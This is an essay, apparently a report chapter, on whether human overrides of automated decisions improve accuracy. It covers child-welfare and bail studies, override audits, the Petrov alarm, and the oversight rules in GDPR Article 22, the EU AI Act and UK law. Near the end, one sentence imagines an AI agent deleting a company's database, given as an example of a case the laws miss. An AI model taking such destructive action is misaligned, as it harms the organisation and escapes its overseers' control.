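A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some evidence on whether human overrides improve decisions. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the program had been misreading some records, often as zeros, which made some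 scores wrong.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done. Staff investigated 66% of all calls the program marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. Investigations of the underrated calls led to services for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for the others, which suggests staff had picked out real problems.

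De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped. Staff could still hear the caller and look up the family's records themselves, so they had the correct facts even when the program's data were wrong. They had also learned the job before the program existed. People hired later might rely on the score more.

The result is encouraging, but the gap between 66% and 57% is modest. Suppose one mandatory mark in ten was a mistake. Staff would then have rejected 34 of every 100 marked calls, only about four of which had been marked by mistake. Many of the other 30 rejections may have been sensible for reasons outside the score, such as a recent investigation of the same family. The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the program should have calculated, but even a correctly calculated score can be a bad prediction.

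### Large errors and small ones

People who could adjust recommended predictions made them less accurate overall in an experiment that Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The researchers asked 292 university students to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, based on short profiles. Some could adjust a recommended prediction, which came from either a statistical model or other people. They were less likely to adjust predictions with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the ones with large errors, they tended to change them by less.

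This conflicts with the experiment on teaching videos, in which experts caught large planted errors more often than small ones. The results probably differ because the experts had watched the videos and could see when a score was absurd, whereas the students had only a short profile. A prediction from a profile is usually far off when the person is unusual in some way the profile does not mention, which a reviewer reading the same profile cannot know.

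The students also liked being able to adjust the recommendation. With that option, they chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human source 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions. An organisation that asked its staff whether overrides were useful would therefore have got a misleading answer.

### When overrides help

Overrides are most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks. The hotline staff heard the caller, and the better judges seem to have recognised which facts outside the score mattered. A manager can ask reviewers to name the fact behind each override and its source. If the same useful fact keeps appearing, programmers can add it to the system, as Angelova and colleagues suggest for bail. People would still have to account for facts too unusual to program, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

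Reviewers also need to find out how their decisions turned out. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that experimental design may partly explain this result, because people who see the correct answer after each case can learn when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

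People can learn the wrong lesson from ordinary experience. A bail judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes but never about jailed ones who would have behaved well, so every mistake she learns of is a reason to be stricter. Useful feedback would include the many released defendants who caused no trouble, and how people like those she jailed behaved when other judges released them.

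An organisation can also limit how much each person may override, most simply by setting a quota. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how a sensible official would use one. Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two cases to go. Overriding in the second case has an even chance of doing no good, and otherwise would gain 200 euros on average. Keeping the override is therefore worth 100 euros on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first case only if it would gain more than 100 euros there. Officials should use overrides early if most gains are similar, but wait if a few are huge.

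Real officials may not ration overrides so carefully. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could also explain this. A more basic flaw of a quota is that a caseworker who has used it up by November cannot help a claimant whom the program mistakes for someone else in December.

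Tying the limit to results is better. At the benefits agency, overriding refusals is worthwhile if more than a quarter of the overridden refusals were wrong. Suppose auditors check ten of a caseworker's overrides and find that four were justified. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker who is right only a quarter of the time would do at least as well in 22% of such checks. If 20 out of 50 were justified, that figure falls to about 1%. The agency could then let this caseworker reverse refusals alone and require those with weaker records to get a colleague's agreement. All caseworkers should be able to correct a plain factual error, whatever their record.

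### How to audit overrides

An audit of overrides starts with a record of what the system recommended, what the reviewer decided and why. The reviewer should write down the reason when making the decision, because people can easily invent a better one once they know the outcome.

If the file contains the right answer, an ordinary sampling audit is enough to show whether overrides improve decisions. The auditors should not know which decisions reviewers overrode, and the sample should include some that reviewers left unchanged, so that the agency also learns how many errors reviewers missed.

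If the decision hides the outcome, the organisation needs some kind of lottery. There are three main kinds:

- **Random assignment of cases to reviewers.** This shows which reviewers get better results, provided the organisation compares them at the same level of strictness. Angelova and colleagues say their method suits any setting where assignment is close to random and the goal is known and measurable.
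- **Random display of the recommendation.** This shows whether the system's advice helps the reviewer, as in Wisconsin. By itself, it does not show whether the reviewer's overrides help.
- **Random cancellation of overrides.** In a small share of cases, the system's decision stands even though the reviewer wanted to change it. This is the most direct test of the overrides themselves.

A bank could use the third kind on small payments. Suppose its software approves 1,000 payments that analysts want to block. The bank blocks 900 and lets the other 100, chosen at random, go through. If 30 of those are fraudulent, about 30% of the analysts' blocks were justified, and the true figure is probably between 21% and 40%. If each fraud costs the bank 50 euros and each blocked honest payment costs it 5, the blocks save money when more than 9% are justified, so the analysts' overrides are worthwhile.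 The test costs the bank about 1,500 euros in fraud.

Nobody should test human overrides by cancelling some at random when the stakes for one person are high. A court could not randomly jail people whom a judge wanted to release, but it can use the existing random assignment of cases to judges. A benefits agency can cancel overrides only in doubtful cases and reopen those cases within days.

Auditors should break the results down by the reason given for each override as well as by reviewer. One caseworker may make too few overrides to judge, but 30 caseworkers together may have cited "applicant seemed evasive" 600 times. If only a tenth of those overrides were justified, the agency can stop accepting that reason without identifying its worst caseworkers.

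### Decisions too rare to audit

These methods need many cases. Angelova and colleagues found a difference of 2.4 percentage points on a rate of about 15%. A simple randomised trial would need about 3,400 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. A missile warning centre with five serious alarms a decade would take more than 13,000 years to collect enough cases for both groups. It also could not randomise, because it would sometimes have to let the computer's warning stand when an officer believed it was false.

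Petrov's 1983 decision to reject a missile attack warning is almost the only evidence on human overrides of rare, high-stakes automated decisions. He was right, but at the usual 95% confidence level, one correct override out of one is consistent with an officer who would be right only 5% of the time. Drills can provide more evidence, and instructors can include both false alarms and simulated attacks so that an officer who rejects every warning does not get a perfect score. But drills cannot reproduce the political tension of a real crisis, which was part of what Petrov had to weigh.

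## Whether some decisions need a human whatever the error rate

Many people would want an officer to judge missile alarms and a judge to pass sentence even if a computer made fewer mistakes. One correct override by Petrov cannot show that officers judge alarms better than computers do, but some of the reasons for wanting a human have nothing to do with accuracy. A person may be owed a hearing and an explanation, someone may have to answer for the decision, and each case may deserve judgement on its own facts. European and British law partly reflect these ideas, and they mostly apply whatever the error rate of the machine or the human.

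### A hearing and reasons

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011) that hearings respect the dignity of people accused of breaking a rule. Unlike a dangerous building that an official condemns, an accused person has a view of what happened and of what the rule means, and officials should listen to it and answer with reasons. Waldron was writing about courts, but his argument also applies to Michigan's MiDAS. On this view, the program wronged even people who had cheated, because it labelled them as frauds without anyone considering their side.

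Aziz Huq, an American law professor, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that human decisions can be just as biased and hard to explain as machine decisions, and that people would often be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. If a program would get half as many benefits claims wrong as clerks do, insisting on clerks doubles the number of mistakes, and a family that cannot pay its rent because of a mistake gains little from knowing that a person made it.

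A hearing can also come after the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while they waited. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let officials stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The court weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. The formula for when an approval gate is worthwhile uses nearly the same quantities, so under this test the error rate affects when a person gets a hearing.

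A later hearing works well for most routine decisions, provided that people can manage until it takes place and know how to ask for it, though many never ask. The agency could keep paying claimants during an appeal, which would remove much of the harm from waiting. A later hearing is not useful for a decision to launch a missile, because it would come too late to prevent the harm.

### Someone to answer for the decision

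The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a weapon chooses its own targets in ways nobody could predict, he thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to punish the machine, so armies should not use such weapons. One could make the same argument about a program that wrongly takes away someone's income.

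The best reply is that whoever deploys a system can answer for that choice. An official who knows that a program will wrongly refuse 5,000 households a year is responsible for accepting that number, even without knowing which households. Adding a human reviewer can obscure that responsibility, and Chiodo and colleagues warn against making the reviewer a scapegoat. They also argue that arrangements that make a system easier to explain unavoidably make it harder to say who is responsible, and vice versa.

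The need for answerability does not by itself justify requiring a human signature on every benefits decision. In Robodebt, the important choice was to use income averaging, and the people who should have answered for it were the ministers and senior officials who ran the scheme. A missile launch is different because the important choice is the launch itself. If a computer made that choice, the leaders who had installed the computer years earlier could answer only for taking that risk.

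### Judging each case as its own

A defendant's risk score is based on how other people with similar records behaved. Even if 90% of them missed court, this defendant might be among the other 10%. Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that "individual justice" means assessing a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases, and that this requires human judgement. Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with other kinds of justice, such as consistency.

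Frederick Schauer had already replied in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that people who think they are judging an individual are usually generalising too. A judge who trusts a defendant with a steady job is relying on an informal, unchecked generalisation about people with steady jobs.

Evidence from Texas gives some support to both sides. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston. After each hearing, the magistrate either released the defendant without requiring money or set cash bail. The researchers looked for short formulas that reproduced each magistrate's decisions from facts in court records, such as age and earlier warrants. They set aside the decisions that no good formula could reproduce. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a short formula matched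 at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a formula that always required cash bail would have matched the magistrates' decisions in 82.5% of cases. The inconsistency between magistrates is more troubling. The same magistrate treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Magistrates may have been applying their own rules rather than considering each defendant individually, so the outcome may have depended on who was on duty.

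The decisions that no formula could reproduce made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The researchers read the records of a sample of these cases, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the database left out. In these cases a person can do something the formula cannot. Manchanda and colleagues do not want to replace judges, and think people will always need a human to turn to when an algorithm or its data are wrong. But a court could meet that need without having a human decide every case from the beginning.

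### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to granting a right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

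Organisations could easily avoid this rule if any human step exempted a decision from it. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every instance. Without this ruling, the applicant could have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and the agency would not have been required to.

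The same court ruled on the duty to give reasons in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not enough.

Article 22 therefore applies when a decision has a significant effect and no human really makes it, whatever the error rate. A bank whose program wrongly refuses one applicant in 1,000 needs one of the three exceptions, while a bank whose clerks wrongly refuse one in 20 does not. Under an introductory passage of the GDPR, organisations should minimise the risk of errors in profiling, but Article 22 sets no maximum error rate and does not require them to count errors.

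The rule may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that a contract can justify automation even if a human could have made the decision. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package of data law changes on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow.

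### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bases its oversight requirements on what a system is used for. It lists "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, scoring creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, and also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

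These duties depend on the stakes and apply even if a human makes the final decision. They do not generally require a person to approve each case. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, so a low error rate could justify lighter oversight but could not remove the duty. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must state in the instructions.

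The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But national or EU law can waive the need for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are some of the uses in which a false match can do the most harm.

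None of this was yet in force for high-risk systems in December 2026. The listed uses were due to come under the rules in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates:

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for the listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
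| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) regards the Act as overregulation and calls the amendments more cosmetic than real because they mainly bought time.

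The amendments left Article 14 unchanged, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but they weakened a general duty to train staff who work with AI. Organisations must now support their staff's knowledge of AI, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The rules exempt older systems until they are redesigned, so a lender can keep a credit model exempt indefinitely by not redesigning it. This gives lenders an incentive to keep the kind of model most likely to become inaccurate as their customers change.

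### Britain's more permissive rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In the EU an organisation needs one of three exceptions to automate a significant decision. In Britain it can generally do so on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it tells people about the decision, lets them make representations, gives them a way to obtain human intervention, and lets them contest the result.

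Stricter limits still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For these decisions, an organisation generally needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law or contract that makes the decision necessary.

The British rule thus comes close to the view that a hearing can wait until after the decision. Like Article 22, it applies only to significant decisions made without a human, whatever their error rate. The Act's test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and organisations applying it must consider how far profiling led to the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

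### Telling involvement from a signature

In both the EU and Britain, much depends on whether a human really took part. The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight helps answer that question, though it offers no legal interpretation. One mistaken assumption it describes is that no automated decision takes place if a human supervises. The EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one if officials accept a recommendation mainly because a machine made it. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to assume the system is deciding and to oversee it accordingly.

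Human oversight requires more than the formal authority to change a decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

The EDPS draws on research by Sterz and colleagues to set out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that suit the role. Without suitable intentions, a well-informed reviewer with full authority may still let a discriminatory decision through. In experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, the EU's Joint Research Centre found that people were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended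 to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

How often reviewers agree with a system does not show whether they catch its errors. The EDPS mentions an audit which found that, in 95% of cases, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. That figure looks like rubber-stamping but does not prove it. If a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 95% of cases, and so will a reviewer who rejects one recommendation in 20 at random and therefore catches only 5% of the errors. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to check whether the rejected recommendations were wrong, or plant errors and see whether reviewers notice them.

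The same difficulty affects the SCHUFA test. A lender that nearly always follows a score may be drawing on it blindly, or may be checking each application and finding that the score is usually right.

### How well the rules fit the decisions

The four rules have different triggers, and none depends mainly on measured errors:

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires of people | Role of the error rate |
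|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision without a real human decision-maker | Usually, human intervention if the person asks | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk use | Oversight in proportion to the risk | Indirect, as part of the risk |
| AI Act, two-person check | Remote biometric identification | Two separate confirmations before anyone acts | None |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Human intervention if the person asks | None |

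Human intervention on request suits routine decisions fairly well. People who complain are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision, so the official handling complaints sees errors often enough to stay alert. Complainants may also bring a fact that the program lacked. The benefit disappears if the official can see only the original score.

The evidence on rare errors is also a weaker objection to the two-person check than it might seem, because false matches may be common among the cases reviewers see. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, ten of which belong to wanted people. The system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent face in 10,000, or about ten people, so more than half the matches are wrong. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, the two together will confirm 4%. In practice, a close lookalike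 will often fool both. The Act's requirement for separate verification should at least discourage the second reviewer from copying the first.

Continuous human oversight of a very accurate system is harder to justify. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, and awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 asks for, may not prevent it. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 obliges anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so an employer could appoint qualified people, train them and give them a stop button without learning whether their oversight is effective.

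Small, numerous decisions can fall entirely outside the rules. Suppose a payment company wrongly blocks 500,000 card payments a year, each causing the customer trouble worth 4 euros. The total harm is 2 million euros, but a single blocked payment is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The AI Act also excludes financial fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a simple averaging rule like Robodebt's.

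Even where Article 22 applies, it does not require the random audits that would reveal a faulty rule. The EDPS does recommend sampling when there are many decisions, with more checks where risk is high or confidence is low. In American food assistance, by contrast, the government measures errors and penalizes them.

The laws miss some of the gravest decisions. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 22 covers only decisions about identifiable people, so it does not apply to a missile alarm and usually would not apply to an AI agent that deletes a company's database. The agent would probably not count as a high-risk use under the AI Act either. The case for requiring a human is strongest for a missile launch, because no hearing can follow it and someone must answer for that one choice. For launches, people have to rely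 on the nuclear states' own policies and promises.
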